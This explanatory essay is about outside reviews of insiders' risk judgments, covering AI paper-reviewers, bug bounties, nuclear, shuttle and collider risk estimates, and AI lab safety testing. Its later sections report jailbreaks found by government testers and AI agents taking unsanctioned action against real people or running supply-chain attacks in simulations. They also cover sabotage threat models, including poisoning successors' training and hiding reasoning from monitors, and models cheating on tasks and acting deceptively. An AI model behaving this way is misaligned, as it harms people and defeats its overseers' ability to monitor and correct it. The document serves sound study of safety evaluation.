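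AI may make the second kind of check much less work, though it still needs the data. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, had language models reanalyse 180 published studies and compared the results with the original findings. They concluded that models can support systematic audits but shouldn't replace expert judgment.

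### AI reviewers and their false alarms

Language models can also read papers as a peer reviewer does. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated numbers, in 2,500 AI papers that had already passed peer review. GPT-5 flagged an average of 4.7 possible mistakes per paper. The researchers checked 316 of the flags, from 60 papers, and confirmed 263 (83%), which leaves slightly less than one false alarm per paper.

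They planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers to measure how many the checker missed, and it caught 60%. If both rates hold for the whole sample, the average paper contains about 6.5 real mistakes. This estimate is rough because the 60 papers all had at least one flag for a potentially serious problem, and planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

Some flags relied on knowledge from outside the paper. In one case, the authors wrote that a dataset contained 30 million pairs of items, but it contained about 0.3 million. The checker couldn't search the web, so it must have learned the correct size in training.

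Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor. This helps explain an odd result in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), in which three openly available models flagged "clear errors" in most of the published articles they read. One of them did so for more than 90% of the articles in six of the eight journals. Many of these flags may well have been false, but GPT-5 flagged at least one mistake in 99% of its papers, and most of the flags that people checked were right. If nearly every paper contains an error, an editor needs to know which errors matter.

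GPT-5 was also fairly good at identifying which mistakes might be substantive. It put 76 of the 263 confirmed mistakes in this category, and the human checkers agreed on 62 of them. The checkers added another 24 that GPT-5 had not included.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) measured both missed errors and false alarms. The researchers planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers and gave twelve AI reviewers both the altered and the original versions. Some reviewers got a one-sentence request for a referee's report, and others got detailed instructions on what to check. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, combines models from three companies with tools for checking calculations and citations.

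| AI reviewer | Errors found in astrophysics papers | Errors found in machine-learning papers |
|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 71% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 61% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed instructions | 53% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 37% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed instructions | 37% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 12% | 11% |

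Two small models that other researchers had trained specifically to review papers found less than 3% of the errors. How much an AI review catches therefore depends heavily on the model and its instructions.

Reading the cited papers helped catch one type of error, misstatements of what a cited source had found. In the astrophysics papers, Skepthical, which always fetched and read the cited papers, caught 47% of these errors, while no other system caught more than 27%. Claude Code, an AI agent, could have fetched them but never did. On the machine-learning papers, reading the sources gave no advantage, apparently because the models' training had already covered that literature well.

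For most of the systems, fewer than 10% of the flags raised on the original papers were judged clearly false. Flags about mathematics were the exception, with 30% false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

I would be cautious about that last number.

The mathematics checker that ruled on those flags is part of Skepthical, and it may have wrongly dismissed some of them. In the study by Bianchi and colleagues, people checked 316 flags and rejected only 53. About half of all flagged mistakes concerned mathematics, so a false-alarm rate of 67% on the mathematical ones would have produced about twice that many rejections.

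False alarms also aren't always easy to identify. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of 20 papers on computer architecture. The AI missed 111 of the human reviewers' comments, but only six of those were about major problems. It also made between 4 and 54 extra comments per paper, which the study counts as false alarms because no human reviewer had raised the same concern. But human reviewers of the same paper share so few concerns that some of these comments were probably correct. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists assess reviews of papers from Nature journals. One expert praised an AI reviewer for noticing inconsistent definitions that no other reviewer had mentioned.

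Scientists seem to like AI reviews. AAAI, a large AI conference, gave its 2026 submissions AI reviews alongside the human ones, then surveyed authors and reviewers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that the 5,834 responses favored the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. But the survey was optional, and an author can find a review convincing even if it is wrong.

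Several AI reviewers together catch more errors than one, even though language models share many of their mistakes. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers. The best system found 71 and the worst 30, but together they found 93. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which would also have been combined when the reviews were pooled.

All seven of the errors that every system missed were omissions, which Litvak had made by deleting information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake. Omissions are harder to notice because they don't create the kind of contradiction that a wrong number can create with another number in the paper. Reviewers would be more likely to notice them if they worked from a list of what the authors should have reported, drawn up before anyone read the paper.

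## What do external red teams find that insiders miss?

A peer reviewer can object to an error that isn't there, and somebody then has to work out who is right. Software security largely avoids this problem. If an outsider reports a flaw along with an attack that exploits it, the developers can run the attack. If it works, the flaw exists, however often the outsider has been wrong before.

Attacking a system is very different from estimating a quantity. Averaging a good estimate with a bad one can make the result worse, but a list of proven flaws can only grow, so even a much weaker searcher can help by finding flaws the insiders missed. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, of which the company's own team finds 60 and an outsider finds 10. If all 10 are among the team's 60, the outsider adds nothing. If the outsider's finds are unrelated to the team's, about four will be new. If the outsider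 searches only where the team never looked, all 10 will be new.

### Paying strangers to find bugs

Many companies run *bug bounty* programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, studied three years of the programmes for two web browsers:

| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Bounties paid | 501 | 190 |
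| Approximate cost | $580,000 | $570,000 |
| Programme's share of the fixed flaws in security advisories | 28% | 24% |

Outsiders therefore found about a quarter of these flaws. Network Computing quotes the researchers' estimate that either programme cost about as much as one member of a browser security team, at $500 a day. This estimate seems to count only the rewards, not the time staff spent checking reports. Sridhar and Ng (2021) also found bounties cost-effective, using data from HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes and employed Ng.

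The company's own staff might have found the same flaws eventually. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) looked into this in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, using reports up to 2022. Outsiders made 12,221 of the 25,358 valid reports for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and 1,837 of the 6,066 for Firefox.

Insiders and outsiders tended to find different kinds of bugs. In Chromium, insiders most often reported code that accessed memory outside the area set aside for it, while outsiders most often reported code that used memory the program had already released. But 79% of the outsiders' Chromium reports concerned versions already in public use, compared with 50% of the insiders'. Some of the difference may come from which versions people were testing rather than how they think.

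Only about 9% of the flaws in public versions of either browser received a second, independent report. This suggests that searchers rarely find the same flaws, but the figure understates the overlap because nobody can rediscover a flaw after the developers fix it.

### New searchers or more searching?

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) examined 35 bounty programmes on HackerOne. The number of bugs found rose roughly with the number of researchers to the power of 1.1, so twice as many researchers found about 2.1 times as many bugs.

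Each further bug a researcher found in the same bug bounty programme tended to earn a larger reward, but the chance of finding one fell faster than the rewards rose. Many researchers moved to newer programmes. Maillart and colleagues advise companies to recruit people who haven't worked on a programme before, rather than try harder to keep those who have done well.

Their explanation is that everyone brings a particular set of skills and habits, which is another way of describing uncorrelated errors. Suppose only one researcher in ten has the background to notice a certain flaw. If the same person searches ten times, the chance of finding it stays at 10%, because someone without that background will miss it every time. If ten different people search once each, the chance that at least one finds it is about 65%.

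The figure of 2.1 needs some caution because large companies probably have more bugs and also attract more researchers. The data also came from reward records, so people who searched and found nothing seem to be missing. If every researcher in the count has found at least one bug, the number of bugs will rise almost automatically with the number of researchers. People who leave a programme may also still have ideas but see easier money elsewhere. Each new programme launched in a month was associated with one or two fewer reports to each existing programme.

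AI companies have begun to copy the practice. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that British government security experts welcomed new bounty programmes from OpenAI and Anthropic. But *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that 36% of the 264 AI vendors examined had no channel for reporting flaws.

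### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI used the public interface to Claude, and both companies relaxed some outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

Anthropic's tests raised some concerns but didn't suggest that any model was seriously misaligned, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). The o3 model was the most robust, while OpenAI's other three models helped with misuse more readily.

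OpenAI (2025) found that Claude models did well when a user's request conflicted with their earlier instructions. They were weaker than o3 and o4-mini at resisting *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to make a model answer requests it should refuse. In tests of whether models invent facts, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of questions, which avoided many errors but made them less useful.

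A fault in an AI model can be harder to prove than a fault in a browser, because it requires judging whether the model's answer was bad. In one jailbreak test, OpenAI used an automated grader that made mistakes, and Claude performed about as well as o3 once OpenAI allowed for those mistakes.

OpenAI also reused conversations that its testers had designed to expose weaknesses in particular OpenAI models. Claude did better than o3 on these, which OpenAI said was to be expected. A test built around one model's faults can easily miss another's, so outside testers who reuse old tests won't necessarily find problems that insiders missed.

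It is hard to say how much either company learned. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities, but it valued some tests on subjects outside its usual range, such as whistleblowing. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, released that August, was better in several of these areas, but it didn't attribute the improvement to Anthropic's tests.

### Government testers with inside access

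The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has had much deeper access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes AISI's tests of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, which began in May 2025. AISI could examine unreleased prototypes, models with some restrictions removed, internal policies and the reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations. OpenAI also turned off some protections so that AISI could test others separately.

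AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by changing how it enforced its policies, and to others by retraining its monitoring systems. AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end.

Anthropic gave AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), similar access, including documents on weaknesses the company already knew about. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that one discovery led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of just patching the fault.

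These testers were independent but not especially ignorant. They seem to have succeeded because they combined much of the insiders' information with national security expertise and a fresh look at the system. The organisations giving these accounts have reasons to present the work as a success, and they don't say how many of the faults the companies' own staff would have found anyway.

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks online for its users, shows why demonstrating an attack matters. CAISI found two flaws but at first thought attackers couldn't exploit them. After more work, it developed an attack that succeeded about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

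### What is a clean result worth?

A successful attack proves that a fault exists, but attackers who find nothing may simply have stopped too early. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that its testers had found jailbreaks that worked across a wide range of harmful requests in every system they had tested. The expert time needed to find one rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. If the experts had stopped after six hours on the second model, they would have reported a clean result despite a serious weakness.

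Let q be the chance that a system has a serious flaw, and d the chance that a test would find the flaw if it exists. After a clean result, the chance of a flaw is

$$\frac{q(1-d)}{q(1-d) + 1 - q}$$

Suppose there is a 90% chance that a system has a flaw. If a quick test has a 10% chance of finding the flaw, a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw to 89%. If a long test with good access has a 90% chance of finding it, a clean result lowers the chance to 47%. A reader who doesn't know how hard the testers tried, or what they could see, can't tell which of these numbers is closer.

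A test that finds no faults in one system is more informative if it has found faults in others. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions and estimated the cost of a reliable jailbreak. The estimate was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the same testing.

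Two teams that search separately can also estimate how much they have both missed. If they find n₁ and n₂ flaws, with m in common, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose the first team finds 30 flaws and the second finds 20, including three that the first team also found. The second team has found a tenth of the flaws known to the first. If it has also found a tenth of all the flaws, there are about 200, and 153 of them are still unknown. This assumes that the teams' finds are independent. If both teams tend to find the same easy flaws, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

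Results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. The Decoder reported that in April 2026 AISI took six hours to find a general jailbreak for hacking requests to GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how well the final safeguards worked.

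Findings about what a model can't do also go out of date. AISI's 2025 report said that models still struggled with realistic hacking exercises that required success at several stages. A year later, according to *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten the hardest such exercise AISI had built.

### Testers with the same blind spots

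Outsiders can make the same mistakes as the companies they test, even when they are free from commercial pressure. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI had given them internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. Several AI companies had similar incidents that year. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter internet controls and live monitoring that AISI introduced before resuming them.

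Testers may also depend on the technology they are testing. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help find flaws in ChatGPT Agent. This worked, but an AI model that helps test itself could miss the same weaknesses its developers missed, particularly if they also relied on it.

### From a list of faults to a risk

Even a complete list of faults wouldn't show how likely harm is. Atefi and colleagues could identify only 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had exploited, out of more than 31,000 valid reports. The true numbers are probably higher because some attacks go unnoticed. Fixing flaws must also have prevented some attacks. A browser with twice as many reported flaws as another could still be safer if more people had searched it or its flaws were harder to exploit.

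Outsiders may also find faults that attackers don't care about. They reported relatively few faults in the part of Firefox that attackers exploited most often, though 18 cases are not enough to show a reliable pattern.

A fault in an AI model can be even weaker evidence of a real risk. AISI notes that a model's willingness to answer a harmful request may not indicate risk, because the answer could be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. Testers with special access can also find weaknesses that an ordinary attacker would struggle to reach. OpenAI said that AISI, unlike real attackers, had seen non-public information and worked without the threat of a ban.

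Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested whether the model would carry out unrequested attacks during a simulated hacking exercise. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that Astra did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI had turned off the filters meant to block such attacks so it could see what the model would attempt. Estimating the risk of real harm also requires knowing how often people put the model in situations like these, how often the filters fail and how much damage a successful attack would do.

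## How have outsiders fared in reviewing official estimates of rare catastrophes?

In the 1970s, engineers estimated the probability of disaster at American nuclear power plants. None of the country's large commercial reactors had ever melted its core, so the engineers had no accidents to count. They traced thousands of ways in which pumps, valves and operators might fail together, estimated how often each failure happened, and combined the results. They put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

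The operating record was too short to test the engineers' estimate of meltdown risk. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, counted some 300 reactor-years of experience with the largest commercial reactors, all without a meltdown. If the engineers were right, the chance of seeing no meltdowns in that time was 98.5%. If the true risk was ten times higher, the chance was still 86%. The record was only 1.14 times as likely under the engineers' estimate as under the higher one, so reviewers had little choice but to judge the argument behind the estimate.

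### The reactor study and the Lewis committee

The estimate comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which took about 60 people three years and cost $4 million. Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor, directed the study, and the government presented it as independent. But the team worked mainly at the headquarters of the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and an agency employee ran the project day to day.

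Some people inside the agency had doubts from the start. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes an official named Hanauer: "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The published summary showed little of this doubt. It estimated that its probabilities were uncertain by a factor of five in either direction, and that 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteor was.

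Outside critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, attacked the study. After Congressman Morris Udall complained about its summary, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked seven experts, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review it. The group included past critics and defenders of the study, as well as people who hadn't been involved, so its conclusions were much harder to predict from its membership than Team B's had been.

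After a year's work, Lewis and colleagues concluded that the study's error bounds were "greatly understated". They couldn't say whether its probabilities were too high or too low, because they had found mistakes in both directions and nobody knew which were larger. The study overstated the danger by giving operators no credit for improvising during an accident, and understated it by dealing poorly with single causes that can disable several systems at once. In The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television broadcast *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right and that there was no way to measure whether they were.

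Wider uncertainty can raise the expected risk even when an estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. Suppose the figure of 1 in 20,000 is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. The average of 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 2,000 is about 1 in 4,000, five times the original estimate.

Another review, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, drew on earlier critiques from the power industry's research institute. It agreed that the error bars were far too narrow, but did claim to know the direction of the error, concluding that the study's average estimate was most likely 12 times too high.

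In January 1979 the commission accepted the Lewis findings. In a policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), the commission withdrew any endorsement of the study's summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. Ten weeks later, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania.

Over 300 reactor-years, the chance of at least one core melt would have been about 1.5% if the study's figure was right and 14% if the risk was ten times higher. The accident therefore favors the higher figure by about 9 to 1. If the study's figure was 12 times too high, as Science Applications thought, the chance would have been only about 0.1%. One accident can't settle the matter, but it counts most against Science Applications' review, which gave the lowest estimate of the risk.

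The committee's best advice was about which dangers regulators should prioritize. The study had found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed a lot to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues complained that regulators hadn't changed their priorities to match. The accident at Three Mile Island began with a routine disturbance. A valve then stuck open and leaked coolant, and the operators misread what was happening. The insiders' ranking of dangers turned out to be more useful than their estimate of the overall probability, but outsiders had to point out that the insiders' own agency was neglecting that ranking.

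Lewis and colleagues also criticized how both sides had behaved. Almost anything written about reactor safety counted as a "peer comment", whether or not the writer knew the subject, and the good comments got lost among the bad. Part of the commission's staff had developed a "siege mentality" and was still defending a calculation that the committee considered indefensible. Too much outside criticism can evidently make insiders worse at listening.

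The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered a formal peer review of the study's successor in 1989, and it still widely uses this kind of calculation.

### What Feynman found at NASA

The space shuttle's flight record eventually resolved some of the disagreement about its risk. *Challenger* broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, and the physicist Richard Feynman joined the presidential commission that investigated. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman reported that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. He pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

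Before the accident, the flight record was little help in choosing between these estimates. Twenty-four flights without a loss were almost certain if the managers were right and had a 79% chance if the engineers were. By the time NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, two of its 135 flights had ended in a loss, or about 1 in 68. The chance of that result was 24% under the engineers' estimate and less than one in a million under the managers'.

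Feynman could rely on better estimates that people in or near NASA had already made. The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of earlier solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature design and that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. The shuttle had two such rockets, which doubled the risk.

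NASA officials objected that those rockets hadn't carried people. According to one of their documents, a crewed vehicle's "probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

He also collected four estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would fail on a flight:

| Source | Estimate |
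|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The independent engineer wasn't obviously the best judge of the risk from the main engines, which caused neither of the two shuttle losses. If the engines had a 1-in-100 chance of destroying a shuttle on each flight, there was only a 26% chance that they would never destroy one, so the lower estimates fit the record better. However, NASA improved the engines over the years, which makes the record an imperfect test of estimates from 1986.

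The working engineers may have been too optimistic about the shuttle as a whole. collectSPACE reports that a much later internal NASA study put the risk of loss at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, the last of which was *Challenger*'s final flight. At those odds, NASA had a 7% chance of completing 24 flights without a loss, so either it was lucky or the later figures are somewhat high. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin 2011) found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, and dropped substantially only after the accidents had shown what was causing it.

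Feynman's independence mattered because he could question engineers directly and publish what they told him. A reviewer who saw only the managers' report would have struggled to discover that the engineers' risk estimates differed from the managers' by a factor of 1,000. But Feynman was investigating after the Challenger accident had killed seven people, when NASA could hardly refuse to answer him.

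### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory smashes the nuclei of heavy atoms together. In 1999 the physicist Frank Wilczek wrote to *Scientific American* to reassure readers that it wouldn't create black holes. He added that it might conceivably produce *strangelets*, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert everything they touched into the same kind of matter, though he thought a disaster implausible. The strangelets alarmed people more than the black holes had.

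Brookhaven's director asked Wilczek and three other physicists for a safety report. They argued that theory firmly ruled out a catastrophe. As empirical evidence, they added that cosmic rays have struck the Moon with similar energy for billions of years without destroying it. A team connected with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, made a related argument from the rate at which stars explode.

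Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found serious mistakes in how the Brookhaven and CERN groups described their estimates of the risk that a collider would destroy the Earth. Under one set of assumptions, the Moon's survival showed only that the risk was no higher than about 1 in 10,000, which the Brookhaven group called "a comfortable margin of error". The CERN group wrote that it was safe to run the collider for 500 million years, although its calculation allowed a high probability that the Earth would be destroyed within that time.

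Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, argued that these upper bounds on the collider's risk weren't reassuring by themselves. He didn't claim that the collider was dangerous, and he accepted that the true risk is zero if current theory is right. But the CERN team's main bound was 1 in 50 million over ten years, which allows up to 120 expected deaths in a population of six billion. He doubted that anyone would have approved an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people.

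In response, the Brookhaven group refined its calculation to 1 in 100,000, removed the word "comfortable" and declined to say what risk was acceptable. As far as Kent knew, though, the laboratory never sought new approval based on the revised paper, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the original.

*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016) describes other critics, including Judge Richard Posner, who noted that every member of the Brookhaven panel either planned to take part in the research or wanted its results. Johnson, a law professor, also found a mistake in Kent's critique. The published paper gave the Moon bound as 1 in 5,000. Johnson couldn't reproduce this figure and wrote to Kent, who corrected it to 1 in 10,000.

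CERN faced similar questions about its Large Hadron Collider. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) again relied on cosmic rays and concluded that there was no danger. According to Johnson's earlier article, *The Black Hole Case* (2009), CERN never presented this group as independent, and all five members came from its own theory division (the review's title page gives one of them another affiliation). Johnson also writes that newer theoretical work had weakened part of CERN's 2003 safety argument.

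Both colliders have since run for years without harm, but this is almost no evidence about who was right, because even a 1 in 10,000 risk would have left a 99.99% chance of the same outcome. The outsiders clearly corrected the physicists' claims, but there is little sign that they changed any physicist's mind about the danger.

### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

A safety report can't fully account for the possibility that its own reasoning is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how a reader can allow for this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the report's argument is sound. Then

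$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

The report gives only the first probability on the right, the risk if the argument is sound. Suppose this is 1 in 10,000, there is a 5% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and the risk would be 1 in 100 if it did. The total is

$$0.0001 \times 0.95 + 0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.000595$$

This is about 6 in 10,000, and 84% of it comes from the possible flaw. If the estimate in the report had been 1 in a billion, the total would still be 5 in 10,000. Refining the report's estimate would therefore add almost nothing, but a reviewer who can reduce the chance of a flaw is very useful, even without an estimate of the risk.

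A 5% chance of a serious flaw is plausible. In 1954 American weapons designers neglected a reaction involving one form of lithium, so they expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons when it actually yielded 15. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the CERN team's argument about strangelets. Even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one error, far more than the risk the team was trying to bound.

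The Brookhaven collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out that the Earth's long survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be around to notice if it had been destroyed. They offered a new bound to correct for this, but *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* argues that their correction contains a fundamental error.

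### Does this make everything look dangerous?

One objection is that a flaw in a report could just as easily mean the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues answer that when its risk estimate is extremely small, almost any other value is higher.

The complaint that the formula can inflate any small risk is harder to answer. No argument is certain, so a critic could use the formula to forbid dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the warnings before *Challenger* with warnings about AI, considers a similar objection and says it hardly applies to AI because the claimed probabilities are far from tiny.

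The pencil reply works for dangers with no known mechanism, but strangelets have a theoretical one. For dangers like these, the result depends heavily on the risk if the argument is flawed, and Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what that risk is for the Large Hadron Collider. In the example above, lowering it from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million brings the total back to about 1 in 10,000.

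A flaw in a safety argument doesn't create a danger, so if the argument is wrong, the sensible probability to use is roughly the reader's estimate from before they saw it. Two people can therefore agree that a report has a 5% chance of being wrong and still disagree enormously about the danger. The formula doesn't settle that disagreement, but it prevents the report's author from obscuring it with a very small probability.

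A second argument can reduce the risk that remains. One analysis of the Large Hadron Collider argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate. It also argued that if they didn't, similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. In the worked example, a second argument might also have a 5% chance of a flaw, with a risk of 1 in 10,000 as long as either argument is sound. The total risk would then fall from 6 in 10,000 to about 1.2 in 10,000 if the flaws were independent, but only to about 2.7 in 10,000 if they had a correlation of 0.3.

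Kent warns that the two kinds of evidence about strangelets aren't independent, because the bounds from the Moon and stars rely on some of the same theory as the direct argument. So a reviewer who builds a second argument from different assumptions will usually reduce the risk of error more than one who checks the first argument's conclusion from similar assumptions.

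## What have outside reviews of frontier labs' risk judgments added?

Like the engineers who estimated the chance of a reactor meltdown, AI companies have no past catastrophes to count, so they have to argue for their risk estimates. A company's *risk report* sets out how much risk its models pose and why. Anthropic published one as a trial in October 2025, titled *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain that the company's safety policy would require a full argument of this kind once its models became capable enough. They knew of no other leading AI company that had written one.

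The trial concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes by itself that help cause a later catastrophe. Anthropic's staff considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. They argued that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on them, and was unlikely to have lasting dangerous goals.

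The August 2026 report is 186 pages long. Anthropic based its argument about *misalignment* (models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) on eight numbered claims. It also had Claude review the assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so this was not really an outside review.

### October 2025: a question about training

For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the unredacted report and a draft review by an internal Anthropic team. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, and its review describes how one of these assumptions led to a correction.

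Opus 4 can write out its reasoning before it answers, and monitors read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If training punishes a model for reasoning that looks bad, the model may learn to hide its intentions instead of giving them up. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure of this kind on Opus 4. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

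METR didn't know that the first answer was doubtful and couldn't have checked it alone, but it got the insiders to investigate a question they had answered too quickly. This also mattered for METR's main disagreement, that Opus 4 might reason about misaligned goals "instinctually", without writing anything down. Training pressure would make such reasoning more likely.

Some of METR's smaller objections needed no private information. For example, Anthropic had cited how easily Opus 4 could be tricked into ignoring its instructions as a sign that it couldn't carry out complex plans. METR replied that being easy to trick is barely any evidence about a model's capability.

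METR listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues in an earlier version of its review, and 9 minor and 3 significant issues in the published version. Anthropic must have resolved more than 11 issues, because some of those in the published version were new. But the total is a poor measure of how much the argument improved, because a clearer sentence counts the same as new evidence. Based on the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR agreed that the risk was very low.

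Anthropic's internal team reached the same verdict as METR. Bowman and colleagues write that working with both teams led them to substantially revise their account of the dangers and supported changes to how Anthropic trains models. They don't say which team prompted which change, so it is hard to know how much METR added beyond what the internal team would have caught.

METR also tried to check whether Anthropic had answered honestly. It asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the answers to its list, and Anthropic invited volunteers. METR interviewed only one before publishing. That person's account contained no substantial inconsistencies, but one volunteer is a very weak check.

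### March 2026: private answers that helped and hurt

For Claude Opus 4.6, METR again saw an unredacted report and asked more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) records how the answers changed its views:

| What Anthropic told METR privately | Effect on METR's view |
|---|---|
| Why Opus 4.6 refused less often to help with AI safety research | Withdrew a minor objection |
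| The model generally did reason in writing about cheating on impossible tasks | Withdrew a minor objection |
| More results from a scan for training tasks that reward power-seeking | Reduced a significant objection to a minor one |
| The scan had failed on 4% of the tasks | Added some doubt, which a basic human check largely removed |
| How training and scale had changed since Opus 4.5 | Made Opus 4.5's good behavior weaker evidence about Opus 4.6 |
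| An experiment on secretly completing suspicious side tasks had flaws | Slightly less worry about that result, slightly more about other experiments |

A reviewer with only the public report could have made the objections that METR withdrew, and they would have sounded reasonable but been wrong. Anthropic's staff would then have had to spend time answering them, or readers would have trusted the report less than they should have.

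The flaws in the last row of the table meant that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at hiding side tasks than Anthropic had reported, which is reassuring. But METR took them as a sign that other experiments might contain mistakes nobody had caught. That reaction is sensible if most of the remaining risk comes from a possible flaw in the argument.

METR had its own evidence too. While testing how long a task the models could complete, it caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs and Opus 4.5 in five, though it hadn't used identical methods to look for cheating for both models. It also drew on experiments published by other outsiders, including one in which Opus 4.6 behaved deceptively while running a simulated vending business.

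METR didn't consider these behaviors very severe. It argued that Anthropic's assessment had missed some of them and might have missed others, particularly if the model could tell when it was being tested.

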